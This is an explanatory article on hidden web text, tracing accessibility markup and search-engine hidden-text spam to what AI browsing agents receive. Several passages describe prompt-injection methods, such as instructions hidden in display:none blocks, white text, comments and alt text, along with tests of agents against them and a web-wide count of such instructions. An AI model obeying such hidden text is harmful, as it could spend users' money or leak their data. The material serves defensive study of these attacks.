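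Roy Fielding, one of the web's early architects, rejected the objection point by point in *Re: Formal Objection to advancing the HTML Image Description document along the REC track* (2014). Fielding's customers were mostly governments and learned societies that published existing documents and weren't free to redesign them. They used longdesc because it didn't change the visible page. Fielding argued that surveys of popular sites missed these customers, and had come across no misuse among people who used the attribute in earnest. Shelley Powers had earlier questioned the comparison in Burningbird's *w3c html wg decisions hidden longdesc table summary*. Most HTML 4 elements would probably turn out to be misused if someone counted, so misuse alone couldn't show that hidden text was the problem.

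Powers has a point, and alt text is a useful test of it. Alt text is just as invisible to most visitors, but it has fared far better. In its 2025 survey, WebAIM found that 18.5% of images on popular home pages had no alt text, and that 13.4% of those with alt text had something questionable, such as a file name or a repeat of nearby words. Roughly seven images in ten therefore passed an automatic check, against 4% of longdesc attributes in 2007. The checks aren't equivalent, but that doesn't explain so large a gap.

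The more likely difference is whether anybody notices a mistake. Screen readers announce alt text automatically, testing tools check for it, and it is in the same line of HTML as the image. A longdesc pointed to another page, which almost nobody opened. Visually hidden text is closer to alt text, because it sits next to the visible words it supplements and screen reader users hear it as they read the page. It can still fall out of date, but somebody will probably notice.

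### How much unseen text is there, and how often is it wrong?

Two large surveys give current figures. The Web Almanac's accessibility chapter draws on HTTP Archive, which crawls home pages and some inner pages and runs Google's Lighthouse and other tools on them. Mitsue-Links' *Viewing the 2025 Web Almanac, the Current State of Accessibility* (2026) reports that the 2025 edition used data from more than 16 million websites, collected in July 2025. The WebAIM Million covers only the home pages of the top million sites in the Tranco ranking. WebAIM runs its own checker, WAVE, on each page after scripts and styles have taken effect.

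HTTP Archive found aria-label on 70% of desktop pages and 68% of mobile pages. About 66% had an element marked aria-hidden, three percentage points more than in 2024. Use of the usual class names for visually hidden text hardly changed over the year. But counting class names must miss a good deal of this text. O'Hara noticed, for example, that the hidden heading on Facebook has machine-generated class names that don't indicate its purpose.

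Estimates of how common skip links are depend heavily on how they are measured. HTTP Archive detected them on about 24% of pages, while WebAIM found them on 13.7% of home pages in 2025. One in ten of the skip links WebAIM found was broken because the link or its target was missing or inaccessible.

WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026) reports that the February 2026 WebAIM Million scan found an average of 56.1 errors per page, up from 51 the year before. The other 2026 figures below come from Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026) and Lancaster and Cutmore's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (2026).

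| Home pages of the top million sites | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with at least one detected WCAG failure | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| Pages with low-contrast text | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| Pages with an image that has no alt text | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| Pages with an unlabelled form field | 48.2% | 51% |
| Pages with an empty button | 29.6% | 30.6% |
| ARIA attributes per page | 106 | 133 |
| Errors per page, on pages with ARIA | 57 | 59.1 |
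| Errors per page, on pages without ARIA | 27 | 42 |

The most common accessibility failure is low-contrast text, which authors can see on the screen. This counts against the simplest version of the decay argument, that errors last because they are invisible. Pale grey text looks fine to a designer with good eyesight and a good monitor. Authors seem to fix the errors that cause trouble for them, whether or not those errors are hidden.

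The averages in the ARIA rows can't establish that "wrong ARIA is worse than no ARIA", which is what Agiledrop, a web development company, concludes from them. The claim may be true of an individual button, but pages with ARIA tend to be larger and more complicated, and WebAIM itself cautioned in 2025 that ARIA hadn't necessarily introduced the extra errors. The gap between the two groups also shrank from 30 errors to 17 in a year, mainly because pages without ARIA got much worse. The ARIA menus in the 2025 survey are better evidence. WebAIM found that 35% of them created barriers because they lacked the markup or keyboard behaviour that the menu role requires.

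Error rates suggest that when a page's unseen text doesn't match what it shows, the cause is often carelessness, which matters to anyone deciding how far to trust that text. Lancaster and Cutmore report that more than one image in four had missing, repetitive or questionable alt text in 2026. HTTP Archive found that about 8.5% of alt texts ended in a file extension such as .jpg, typically because publishing software had filled in the file name, which benefits nobody. Some bad alt text is deliberate, such as the keywords that site owners once added for search engines.

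The true error rate is certainly higher, because automated tools mostly check whether text is present and can't verify that it is correct. HTTP Archive cites a comparison by the UK government's web team in which every popular tool caught fewer than half of the known errors. If the shop replaced its bin icon with one for gift wrapping and forgot to change the label, a blind customer who pressed "Remove item" would pay for gift wrapping, and the button would still count as correctly named in both surveys.

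## How did search engines tell hidden spam from hidden help?

Long before AI agents, search engines read web pages on behalf of people who would never see all the text in them. Some site owners took advantage of this by writing text for the search engine and hiding it from visitors, because a shop near the top of the results sells more.

The easiest place to hide spam was the keywords meta tag, a line in the head of the HTML where site owners could list a page's topics. Browsers don't display it. About a decade before Google's 2009 statement on the tag, search engines judged pages only on their own content, not on links from other sites (Google, 2009). Site owners soon filled the tag with words that often had nothing to do with the page. Google began ignoring the tag many years before the statement, which confirmed that it had no effect on web ranking. Google therefore said that a company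 needn't worry if a competitor listed its name among their keywords.

Unlike the keywords tag, the description meta tag sometimes appears under a Google search result, where people can read it before they click. Google doesn't use the description for ranking, so stuffing it with keywords doesn't raise a page's rank. Google could ignore the keywords tag entirely because visitors had never relied on it. Hidden text in the body of a page was harder to deal with because some of it was there for visitors.

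### Why hidden words worked

*Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) divides web spammers' methods into boosting, which raises a page's rank, and hiding, which has no effect on rank but conceals the boosting from visitors and from the search companies' own editors.

Hidden words could boost a page because search engines scored pages partly by counting words. A standard measure, TF-IDF, multiplies two numbers for each word in the query and adds up the results:

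score = sum of TF × IDF

TF is the word's share of the text on the page, and IDF is higher for words that fewer documents contain. In the example from Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, so its TF is 0.2. It appears in 4 of 40 documents, which gives a simplified IDF of 10, so the page scores 0.2 × 10 = 2. If the page's author adds "apple" another 30 times in white on a white background, the word makes up 36 of 60 words. TF rises to 0.6 and the score triples to 6, while the page looks the same. Search engines combined scores like this with other evidence, especially links, so the real gain would have been less predictable.

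The taxonomy has three classes of hiding, which differ in where the machine's version and the visitor's version separate.

| Class | What happens | How a search engine can look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Content hiding | Everyone gets the same file, but the browser draws some of it so that nobody can see it | Work out what the page looks like on screen |
| Cloaking | The server recognises the search engine's crawler, by its network address or the name it gives, and sends it a different file | Visit the page as an ordinary browser would |
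| Redirection | The search engine indexes one page, but a visitor's browser jumps to another as soon as it loads | Read the redirect instructions and run the scripts |

Cloaking could also be harmless. A few sites sent crawlers a copy without advertisements and menus, and Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina thought some search engines might welcome this. They defined spam by its purpose, as a deliberate attempt to gain a rank that the page's true value doesn't justify. From three samples that researchers had checked by hand, they estimated that 10–15% of the content on the web was spam. That estimate includes link schemes and copied text, and they knew of no published figures for how common each technique was.

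### BMW's doorway pages

In February 2006, Google removed BMW's German site from its index for breaking its rules. Cutts, writing for Google's spam team, explained in *Ramping up on international webspam* that a search engine visiting a page about new cars would read one text, while a script immediately sent a customer's browser to a different address. According to DW's *Google Removes BMW's German Web Site From Search Index* (2006), Google said the site's code repeated popular search terms such as "new cars" and "used cars" where visitors wouldn't see them. Pages built to attract searches and redirect visitors are called doorway pages.

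Under the taxonomy, this was redirection because the server didn't have to send two different files. The distinction didn't matter to Google, whose guidelines told site owners not to "present different content to search engines than you display to users".

BMW denied manipulating anything. The Irish Times' *Google removes BMW from results* reports its argument that a doorway page about used cars led people to BMW's used-car pages, which is presumably what they wanted. Osborne Clarke's *BMW site blacklisting raises issues* gives a better defence from the agency that built the pages, which said the real site was in Java, so search engines couldn't read it without some substitute.

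Web authors often provide text substitutes, such as alt text, for content that software can't read. Cutts accepted the general idea. In the comments on a second post, *Recent reinclusions*, he told a reader not to worry about offering a text version of a site built in Flash, an animation format. Visitors can open a text version and compare it with the original. But BMW's doorway pages sent customers to another page before they could read the first, so they had no practical way to check that the two matched.

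BMW took the pages down, and Google restored the site within about a week. Owners of small sites complained in the comments that they had waited months for an answer. Cutts replied that Google had to weigh removing spam against losing sites that many people look for by name. Someone who searches for BMW wants BMW's site, even if it has broken the rules. Google couldn't remove just the offending part, because the doorway pages were at the top level of the site.

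### What does Google's hidden-text rule forbid?

Google (2007) told site owners to "avoid hidden text or hidden links". Google's current *Spam policies for Google web search* defines the abuse more carefully, as placing content on a page "solely to manipulate search engines" in a way that human visitors can't easily view. Its examples are white text on a white background, text behind an image, text positioned off screen, text with zero size or opacity, and a link on a single small character.

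The policy then lists four kinds of hidden content that are acceptable:

- accordions and tabs that show and hide content
- slideshows that cycle through images or paragraphs
- tooltips that appear when a user interacts with something
- text that only screen readers can reach, if the author means it to improve the experience of the people using them

Off-screen positioning is among the examples of abuse, but the shop could use it to hide both the word "Was" and a list of fifty kettle brands. Google allows the first and forbids the second because they serve different purposes.

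Software can test most of these exceptions. It can click a tab to see whether a panel opens, wait for a slideshow to advance, or hover over an icon until the tooltip appears. It can't test the screen reader exception this way, because that exception depends on the author's intention. Someone has to judge whether the words would help a blind visitor.

Google can still act against hidden text that isn't "solely" manipulative, such as a heading that helps blind customers find their way around but also mentions kettles four times. Its rule against keyword stuffing applies whether or not anyone can see the words, and it reserves the right to act against any spam it detects, including kinds that the policy doesn't describe.

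The policy refers to "human visitors" but does not specify which. Most of the forbidden methods leave the text in the accessibility tree, where a screen reader can read it aloud, so blind people may well be the only human visitors who receive the spam.

### How collapsed text came to count

Google was slower to accept closed panels than the current policy suggests. Southern's *Google Says it is Now OK to Put Content Behind Tabs* quotes an earlier explanation by Google's John Mueller. People felt misled when they opened a page and couldn't find a phrase from the search results because it was inside a closed tab, so Google had begun to "actively ignore" information that wasn't directly visible.

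This changed when Google prepared to index the mobile version of each page instead of the desktop version, because designers can't fit much on a phone screen without folding some of it away. In November 2016, Google's Gary Illyes said that content hidden for the user's convenience should have full weight under the new system. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Confirmed Again* (2017) reports Mueller's explanation that Google thought very important content should be visible on a desktop, but on a phone it would treat text in tabs as normal content even if the tabs were closed at first.

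Not everybody believed this. *Mobile first test*, by the marketing agency Dejan, compared the same text on two sites, collapsed on one and open on the other, and the open version ranked higher for every query tested. Two sites can differ in other ways that affect ranking, so the test is suggestive at best. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: We Index & Rank Content In Accordions & Tabs Fully Despite Some Studies*, Illyes rejected such findings in 2018 but said the collapsed words might not appear in bold in the results.

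According to Google's *Mobile site and mobile-first indexing best practices*, site owners may move content into accordions, but Google won't load anything that needs a click, a swipe or typing first. Google can therefore index the shop's returns policy if it loads with the page in a closed panel, but not if a script fetches it from the server only when a customer opens the panel. An agent that can open the panel would find the policy in both cases.

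### Keywords in alt text

Spammers could exploit alt text, the hidden descriptions that people who can't see the pictures depend on. Google uses these descriptions, along with image recognition and the rest of the page, to work out what a picture shows. A shop therefore has a reason to add search terms to them, and customers who can see the pictures won't notice.

Customers who can't see product images have to listen to the keywords stuffed into the alt text. The Bureau of Internet Accessibility's *Accessibility Tips* gives the example of a car seat cover whose alt text names the product and then describes it three more times in slightly different words, so a screen reader user hears all four. *Long Alt* (Roselli, 2024) includes keyword stuffing among the ways authors make alt text too long for people to use, and notes that other visitors may also encounter it when they have a poor connection.

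*SEO Tricks Make Browsing The Web For The Visually Impaired Really Bad* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2022) reports that a screen reader user told Mueller about stuffed alt text and tiny invisible images with keywords attached, which made pages hard or impossible to use. This is one person's account, and the rest of the evidence is mostly specialists' judgement, so it's unclear how much time the practice has wasted or how many customers it has driven away. Automated surveys would probably miss cases like the car seat cover.

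In its guidance, Google asks authors to write useful alt text that fits the page and to avoid filling it with keywords. But Google also gives them an incentive to add keywords by using alt text in search. Shops would have a similar incentive to stuff ARIA labels with keywords if agents used those labels to choose products.

### Hidden words in e-mail

Junk mail senders have also used hidden text to make a message look ordinary. Many spam filters learn which words are common in junk and which are common in wanted mail. A sender can add a block of everyday words in the background colour, so that the recipient sees a short advertisement while the filter processes text that more closely resembles wanted mail.

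Suppose a crude filter blocks any message in which more than 20% of the words are suspicious. It stops an advertisement with 10 suspicious words out of 40, or 25%. If the sender hides 60 harmless words underneath, the share falls to 10% and the advertisement gets through. Real filters weigh words in more complicated ways, but adding harmless words can work against them too.

Honest senders also hide text in e-mail. Newsletters often begin with a hidden line that mail programs show as a preview in the inbox, so a filter that rejected all hidden text would reject a lot of wanted mail. A filter can instead compare the visible text with the full text and treat a large mismatch as a sign of spam. A mail filter is closer to an agent than a search engine is, because it has to decide as each message arrives. But its mistakes are usually reversible, since the recipient can check the junk folder.

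### What does a search engine have that an agent lacks?

Google can judge why text is hidden because it has evidence from far beyond the page. It generally presumes that a page matches the quality of the rest of its domain. Links also help because, as Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina observed, reputable pages seldom point to spam. A search engine could also detect if the same odd hidden paragraph appeared on thousands of unrelated sites, whereas someone who saw it once might think it was a clumsy label.

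Google can also revise its judgment of a site later. Google's *Google Search spam updates and your site* tells owners of sites affected by a spam update that improvements may help if its automated systems detect them "over a period of months". Staff review difficult cases, and since April 2026 they may act on reports from users, according to Google's *Latest documentation updates*. A site that breaks the rules can drop in the results or disappear from them, and BMW's quick response suggests that this threat works on companies that depend on being found.

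Google often doesn't have to judge the author's intent, because it disregards spammy hidden text and keeps the page. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: We Ignore Hidden Text On A Page* (2023), Mueller says that some sites with such text may have it by accident and are still useful.

| | Search engine | Agent reading one page |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from elsewhere | The rest of the site, the links to it and a large part of the web | Usually just the few pages that its task involves |
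| Time to decide | Can revise a ranking months later | Has to decide before its next action |
| Human help | Trained reviewers and reports from the public | The user, who delegated the task to save effort |
| Penalty for abuse | Demotion or removal from the results | Leaving the site, which costs the shop one sale |
| Cost of wrongly ignoring honest text | A slightly worse ranking for one page | Possibly a failed task, if the text was the label on a button |

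The company that runs an agent could make up for some of this. It could collect reports from many users' sessions, keep a list of dishonest sites and have staff examine suspicious pages. That would help with sites the company already knew about, but the agent would still have to judge for itself any page that nobody had checked or that had changed since it was checked.

An agent has some advantages over the search engines of 2005. It can open panels, and it can interpret a hidden sentence well enough to judge whether it would be useful to a blind customer. It can also take its user's goal into account. For someone buying a kettle, a hidden "Was" before an old price is relevant, but a list of fifty other brands isn't.

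### Is a ranking signal too different from a command?

A hidden keyword can at most move a page up the search results, and the searcher still reads the page and can go back if it's useless. An agent that follows a hidden instruction might spend the user's money or send their data elsewhere, possibly before the user has seen anything. Search engines remained useful when perhaps a tenth of the web was spam, but users wouldn't accept an agent that followed strangers' instructions on a tenth of the pages it read.

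The objection is right about the stakes, and it also identifies a remedy that search engines had and agents often lack, which is to give hidden text partial weight. Google could give collapsed text less weight for years and then restore its full weight. An agent can't partly follow an instruction to press "Pay now", but it can stop and ask its user.

The analogy holds better for how the text takes effect, since neither a keyword nor an instruction does anything until a machine gives it weight. The keywords tag stayed on millions of pages after Google stopped counting it, but it no longer affected Google's rankings, regardless of who had written it or why. An agent's developer can similarly decide that the agent may use text from a web page as information but never follow it as instructions, though getting a language model to obey that rule is much harder than getting a search engine to ignore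 a meta tag.

Some hidden text aimed at agents makes a claim rather than giving a command. A hidden claim that a kettle is the best-reviewed on the market is meant to influence a choice, much as hidden keywords were, and an agent that follows no instructions from web pages could still believe it. Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that in May 2026 Google extended its definition of spam to attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search results. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* notes that this added no new rules, and lists hidden text among the practices that the existing rules already covered.

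The decline of hidden spam in search doesn't show that the problem will fade for agents. Search Engine Land's *Hidden prompt injection*, an article by a marketing consultant, argues that hidden commands no longer work on AI models, just as hidden keywords stopped working on search engines. Its author tried one page containing a concealed instruction in two AI products, and neither followed it. That result can't establish how agents handle instructions written by someone who has already tested them against the same products.

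## What do AI agents receive when they open a web page?

A language model relies on other software to load a web page, turn it into text or a picture, and pass it the result. The software usually repeats this after each click. Developers can choose from four common inputs: extracted plain text, HTML, a snapshot of the accessibility tree, and a screenshot. Each leaves out something that another includes, so the choice affects what the model can take into account.

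### How software prepares each input

The simplest method is text extraction, in which a program reads the HTML and keeps the words between the tags. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) explains that the extractor doesn't apply the page's CSS, so a block set to display:none "is still a block of text". An agent can use the extracted text to answer a question about the page, but not to operate the page. *The Accessibility Tree Is How AI Agents Read Your Site* (Search Engine Journal, 2026) makes the same point about copies of pages in Markdown, a lightly formatted plain text. A Markdown copy doesn't show which words are a button or whether the button is disabled.

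An agent that receives HTML gets the tags and attributes as well as the text, either as the server sent them or after the page's scripts have run. Developers often trim the HTML before giving it to the agent because it can be very long. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) cites pages of 40,000 to 500,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process.

For a tree snapshot, the software writes out the accessibility tree as text, with a numbered line for each object. To press a button, the model replies with the number, and the software finds the matching element and clicks it. Here is how the bin button from the shop basket might look in HTML:

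```html
<div class="basket-line__actions">
  <button type="button" class="btn btn--icon"
          aria-label="Remove item">
    <svg class="icon" aria-hidden="true" viewBox="0 0 24 24">
      <path d="M6 7h12l-1 14H7L6 7z"/>
    </svg>
  </button>
</div>
```

In a tree snapshot, the same button takes one line:

```
ref=12 button "Remove item"
```

The difference can be much larger on real sites. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), written by the founder of a company that makes such an agent, gives the example of a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" that takes more than 100 lines in HTML and two in the tree snapshot.

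A screenshot shows the part of the page in the browser window. The model has to recognise the controls and choose where to click. To help, some systems use the DOM to find the clickable elements and draw a numbered box around each. Vardanyan found that this works when there are few controls, but on a calendar with cells 24 pixels wide, the labels overlap and make the picture unreadable. According to *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), an agent with only a screenshot also has to scroll to find a button further down the page, whereas a tree snapshot may already list it.

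### Which text gets through?

The table below applies the four methods to the seven pieces of text on the basket page, plus some words painted in a canvas.

| Text on the page | Extracted text | HTML | Tree snapshot | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current price | Yes | Yes | Yes | If in view |
| The aria-label "Remove item" | No | Yes | Yes | No, only the icon |
| The visually hidden word "Was" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
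| The service charge marked aria-hidden | Yes | Yes | No | If in view |
| The returns policy in a closed panel | If it loaded with the page | If it loaded with the page | Not until opened | Not until opened |
| The HTML comment | No | Yes, unless trimmed | No | No |
| The off-screen paragraph for AI assistants | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Words painted in a canvas | No | No | No | If in view |

The tree snapshot contains everything in the "exposed" column of the four-way table and nothing from the other column. The screenshot contains as much of the "rendered" row as fits in the window. The HTML contains text from all four cells, but not the text drawn on the canvas.

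Text extraction keeps display:none text, which neither sighted nor blind visitors normally receive, and drops the aria-labels that blind visitors need. It also discards the evidence that text was hidden, so the model receives an off-screen paragraph in the same form as a visible one. A developer who wants the model to treat hidden text differently has to mark it before extraction.

Saxton tested this in September 2026 with a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants. They were in an HTML comment, a display:none block, white text on a white background, an image's alt text, a one-pixel element marked aria-hidden, and a visible note. The extractor dropped the comment and the alt text but passed the other four to the model as ordinary text. A sighted visitor would have seen only the visible note. The model answered the question about bins and followed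 none of the instructions. This was one person's test of a home system, so it is better evidence of what extractors pass on than of how models respond.

Under the browser rules described earlier, untrimmed HTML from the same page would have included all six instructions. A tree snapshot would have included the three in the white text, the alt text and the visible note. A screenshot would have shown only the visible note.

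### What do vendors say their products read?

OpenAI made the clearest public statement when it said that ChatGPT Atlas relied on ARIA labels and roles, but Atlas is no longer a current product. Willison (2025) recorded the statement on 21 October 2025, the day the browser launched, and it was still on OpenAI's help site in July 2026. That month, *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reported that Atlas would close on 9 August and that its agentic browsing would move to the ChatGPT desktop app. By the end of November, OpenAI had replaced the help page's content with *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, which covers bookmarks and passwords for former users and has no advice about ARIA for site owners.

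Even while Atlas was running, the statement may have been incomplete. In Vardanyan's tests in October 2025, Atlas behaved like an agent that worked from screenshots, and sometimes spent several minutes trying to pick a date from a calendar. Search Engine Journal reports that an earlier OpenAI model, Computer-Using Agent, also worked mainly from screenshots. Atlas could have used both inputs, and OpenAI didn't disclose how it combined them.

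OpenAI's newer documents are less specific. For the Chrome extension of Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI says the model's context can include screenshots and "text Codex reads from a page". That text could come from the HTML or the accessibility tree. On a Mac, the desktop app's Computer Use feature requires Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions. The Accessibility permission lets a program read other programs' accessibility trees, but a program also needs it to click and type, so the requirement doesn't show whether Codex reads those trees.

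In the desktop app's built-in browser, websites can also offer functions directly to ChatGPT. OpenAI calls these "site tools" and describes ordinary browsing as the fallback. A shop could offer a tool for looking up returns policies, which the agent could use without opening the panel. The agent also receives the site's descriptions of its tools, which a customer probably won't see.

Microsoft is more explicit about Playwright MCP, which connects AI models to Playwright, a program for controlling browsers. Search Engine Journal quotes Microsoft's documentation as saying that Playwright MCP "uses Playwright's accessibility tree, not pixel-based input". It also quotes a tool description, provided to the model, which says that a tree snapshot "is better than screenshot". These statements are about Playwright MCP, not every Microsoft product that reads the web.

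Google's guide for web developers describes agents' inputs in general. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, has its own format for preparing page content for AI. Leventhal's code review, quoted earlier, was about making that format omit content marked aria-hidden. An agent that received a page in this format would miss the basket's service charge, even if it never read the accessibility tree.

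Anthropic's computer-use feature gives Claude screenshots of a desktop, while the company's Chrome extension has a tool that returns a page's elements as an accessibility tree.

The evidence on Perplexity's Comet browser comes from a rival browser maker, Brave. Vardanyan describes a 2025 demonstration by Brave's security team in which instructions hidden by methods such as white text or HTML comments reached Comet when a user asked for a summary. If comments did get through, Comet was passing the model something close to raw HTML at the time, though it may well have changed since.

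The title of Search Engine Journal's article is therefore too sweeping, since the article itself describes tree-based, screenshot-based and combined systems. A site owner can't assume that an agent received a particular label just because a screen reader would announce it.

### Which input works best?

The best way to present a page depends on the model. Enomoto and colleagues, at the Japanese company NEC, gave the same 330 tasks to a range of models and changed only how they presented each page. The tasks came from WorkArena, a set of tests on a commercial workplace platform, and included sorting lists, filling in forms and ordering equipment.

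| | Tree | Tree and screenshot | HTML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average input per step, in tokens | 6,720 | 7,446 | 56,653 |
| Success: GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 55.8% | 59.7% | 73.3% |
| Success: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Success: Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model | 45.0% | 44.8% | 39.8% |
| Success: gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, high reasoning | 46.4% | Doesn't accept images | 27.6% |

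The token counts are for GPT-5.1, which gained 17.5 percentage points from HTML while reading more than eight times as much text. Part of the gain probably came from layout information. The HTML in this experiment included style details such as which elements were on top of others, and the stronger models clicked on overlapping elements less often. The small open model more often referred to elements that didn't exist, apparently because it couldn't process the longer input reliably.

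GPT-5.1 also gained more from HTML when it had more time to reason. More capable models have come out since then, so developers have a growing reason to supply HTML. Supplying it would also give agents the most text that no visitor receives.

Search Engine Journal argues that developers prefer the tree partly because screenshots use many tokens. In the NEC experiment, however, a screenshot added only about 700 tokens, roughly a ninth of the tree's length. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that including the tree usually made tasks in desktop programs take much longer, although that comparison used only one task per program.

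Shopping tests favour the tree more clearly. For *WebMall*, Peeters, Steiner and colleagues (2025) built four simulated electronics shops and gave agents 91 tasks, such as finding every offer for a particular processor. In results they added in 2026, GPT-5.4 completed 69% of the searches for specific products with the tree alone and 52% with the tree and a screenshot. They concluded that screenshots sometimes help but can't replace the tree. The drop is odd, since the agent with the screenshot also had the tree, but it amounts to only a few tasks because the 91 tasks were divided into five groups.

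Ishmam and Marino (2026) found in *TimeWarp* that agents did worst with screenshots. They rebuilt an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six designs from different periods of the web, keeping the tasks the same. One small open model succeeded on 24.3% of tasks with HTML, 23.0% with the accessibility tree and 0.6% with plain screenshots. When the screenshots had numbered boxes, its success ranged from 2.6% to 21.4% depending on the design. A redesign can change a page's appearance completely while leaving its headings and links much the same. But these were weak models, so their failures don't show how well a leading model trained on screenshots would do.

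Some researchers have chosen screenshots despite such results. *OS-Omni* (November 2026), a benchmark for agents that work across operating systems, uses only screenshots in its main experiments because every platform can supply them, while accessibility trees may be incomplete or missing. It describes this choice as in line with a recent trend towards agents that work from what is on the screen.

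### What happens on badly built pages?

The usefulness of a tree snapshot depends on the quality of the page's markup. If a shop doesn't label its bin icon, the snapshot contains a button with no name, and the agent has to guess what it does or look at a picture. The February 2026 WebAIM survey found empty links on 46.3% of popular home pages, according to Search Engine Journal.

*Affora* (Gao, 2026) measured how much such faults matter by building sixty kinds of page component, such as menus and date pickers, in plain HTML and in eight popular code libraries. A mid-tier model succeeded 91% of the time with plain HTML and between 68.3% and 86.7% with the libraries. In a separate series of repairs, correcting the roles and names raised success from 43% to 67%, and also making choices and current settings available in the page raised it to 90%. Many of the failures involved choices that weren't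 in the page until someone opened a menu, which a better label on the menu can't fix.

This may explain why adding ARIA and structured data without changing the interface didn't help. Agents completed 46 of 60 tasks before the addition and 45 after. Gao worked alone and used small and mid-tier models, so the exact figures may not apply to the best agents.

Another problem is that an agent may miss the control it needs if it ignores everything hidden. WebShop, a simulated shop that many researchers use, hides the real buttons for choosing product options, much like the hidden checkboxes O'Hara describes. In Gao's results, agents fully completed 9 of 117 attempts on the original shop and 80 of 117 after Gao extended the repairs to cover these hidden buttons.

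In *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents*, Elnaffar and Rashidi (2026) made an ordinary and an improved version of a shop, with the same products and prices, and ran agents on them 300 times. The rate of full success was 49.3% on the ordinary version and 89.3% on the improved one, and the average number of steps fell from 9.31 to 6.49. The improved shop had more ARIA labels, but it also had separate data files, explicit product identifiers and pages of supporting evidence, so the gain can't be attributed to the labels alone. Much of the added material was for machines, so making a site easier for agents can also add text that its customers never see.

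### What does an agent miss when it reads only the tree?

Most warnings about hidden text concern words that the agent receives and the user doesn't see. An agent can also miss words that the user can see. Suppose the goods in a basket cost £38 and there is a £4 service charge marked aria-hidden, which removes it from the accessibility tree. An agent that reads only the tree may tell its user that the total is £38, and the user may then approve a payment of £42. A sighted user who delegates the task can therefore miss the same information as a blind customer who uses a screen reader.

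A misplaced aria-hidden attribute or a canvas can cause this without any dishonesty. Besides Google Sheets, Vardanyan names the design programs Figma and Canva as applications that work mainly through a canvas, and *Region4Web* (2026) lists canvas pages among those where its own tree-based method has less information to use.

In other cases the words are in the tree but their connection to the rest of the page is missing. Vardanyan describes sites that show help text next to a field on the screen but put it at the very end of the HTML, with nothing to link it to the field. If a note beside one product in the basket, saying "final sale, no returns", were coded the same way, an agent might find it at the bottom of the snapshot and not know which product it applied to. Similarly, if a snapshot doesn't show which elements a pop-up window covers, the agent may try to click one of them.

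Benchmarks probably understate these problems. *Region4Web* was tested on WebArena, a set of simulated sites with consistently good accessibility trees, and acknowledges that the trees of real sites vary in quality. A developer can't infer from a high score on such simulated sites how often an agent will miss a charge or a condition on the open web.

Many developers therefore combine inputs. Vardanyan's agent normally reads the accessibility tree and takes a screenshot when it needs one. It completed about 85% of 53 browser challenges, compared with about 50% reported for earlier agents and 95.7% for people. *Tactile* (2026), a similar system for desktop programs, uses text recognition and images when the accessibility data isn't good enough.

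This arrangement works best when the agent can tell that something is missing. An unnamed button or an empty area where a spreadsheet should be gives it a reason to look at the screen. It has no such reason to suspect a missing service charge, because a basket with a product, a price and a payment button looks complete. To catch the charge, the agent would have to compare the tree with a screenshot before paying, even when nothing seemed wrong. A screenshot added about 700 tokens in the NEC experiment, so this check would take little compute.

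## How often does hidden web text address AI systems, and does it work?

Text containing instructions for AI systems is rare on the public web, and most of it never appears on a screen. Khodayari and colleagues made the fullest count. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, sorted the instructions they found by position and purpose, and tested whether language models followed them.

### How rare is it?

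The addresses came from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and belonged to 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). The researchers collected phrases typical of prompt injection from earlier studies and reports, added variants, and searched every page for the resulting 3,963 phrases. They also searched for such phrases in Censys and Shodan, two search engines that catalogue computers connected to the internet.

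A matching phrase is weak evidence by itself, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same words. Two reviewers therefore checked the 31,206 matches, grouping identical passages, and kept the 15,387 that functioned as instructions to an AI system.

Common Crawl supplied 12,075 of these instructions, on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. HTTP Archive found aria-label on roughly 70% of pages, so hidden text on a random page is almost certainly there for an ordinary reason.

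The count is a minimum because a search for known English phrases misses other languages, unusual wording and words inside images. Common Crawl also contains little content that requires a login, and if a site used cloaking to show an instruction only to AI agents, the archive's crawler would have received a version without it.

Far fewer than 15,387 people must have written these instructions, because most of the instructions are copies. 54 templates account for 95% of them. One template appears on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts in the full collection, apparently always in the same non-standard field, which suggests that those sites share software or an owner. Another appears 1,262 times on a single site.

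### Where are the instructions?

| Where the instruction was | Number | Share | Which agents would receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | 51% | Only those given the server's raw response |
| HTML elements, such as paragraphs | 4,608 | 30% | Depends on the hiding method and the agent's input |
| Structured data | 1,996 | 13% | Mostly those given untrimmed HTML |
| Comments | 675 | 4% | Those given untrimmed HTML |
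| Page metadata | 221 | 1% | Mostly those given untrimmed HTML |

HTTP headers are lines of technical information that a server sends before the page. Extracted text, HTML, tree snapshots and screenshots all leave them out, so an ordinary web agent would never receive the instructions in headers, which were the largest group in the study. Censys and Shodan may have inflated that group, but headers still carried about 45% of the instructions in Common Crawl. The structured data was mostly JSON-LD, which site owners add to a page to give search engines facts about it.

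Of these, browsers draw only the HTML elements, so Khodayari and colleagues class the rest, 70% of the instructions, as invisible by nature. To check the other 4,608 (30%), they loaded the pages in Chrome in January 2026 and examined how the browser drew each element. They classed 2,703 as concealed and 236 (5.1%) as visible. Another 1,583 had disappeared since October, and the rest were on pages that wouldn't load. In all, about 87% of the 15,387 instructions were invisible, and most of the remaining 13% had disappeared before the check. Among the instructions in HTML elements that the researchers could still find, 8% were visible.

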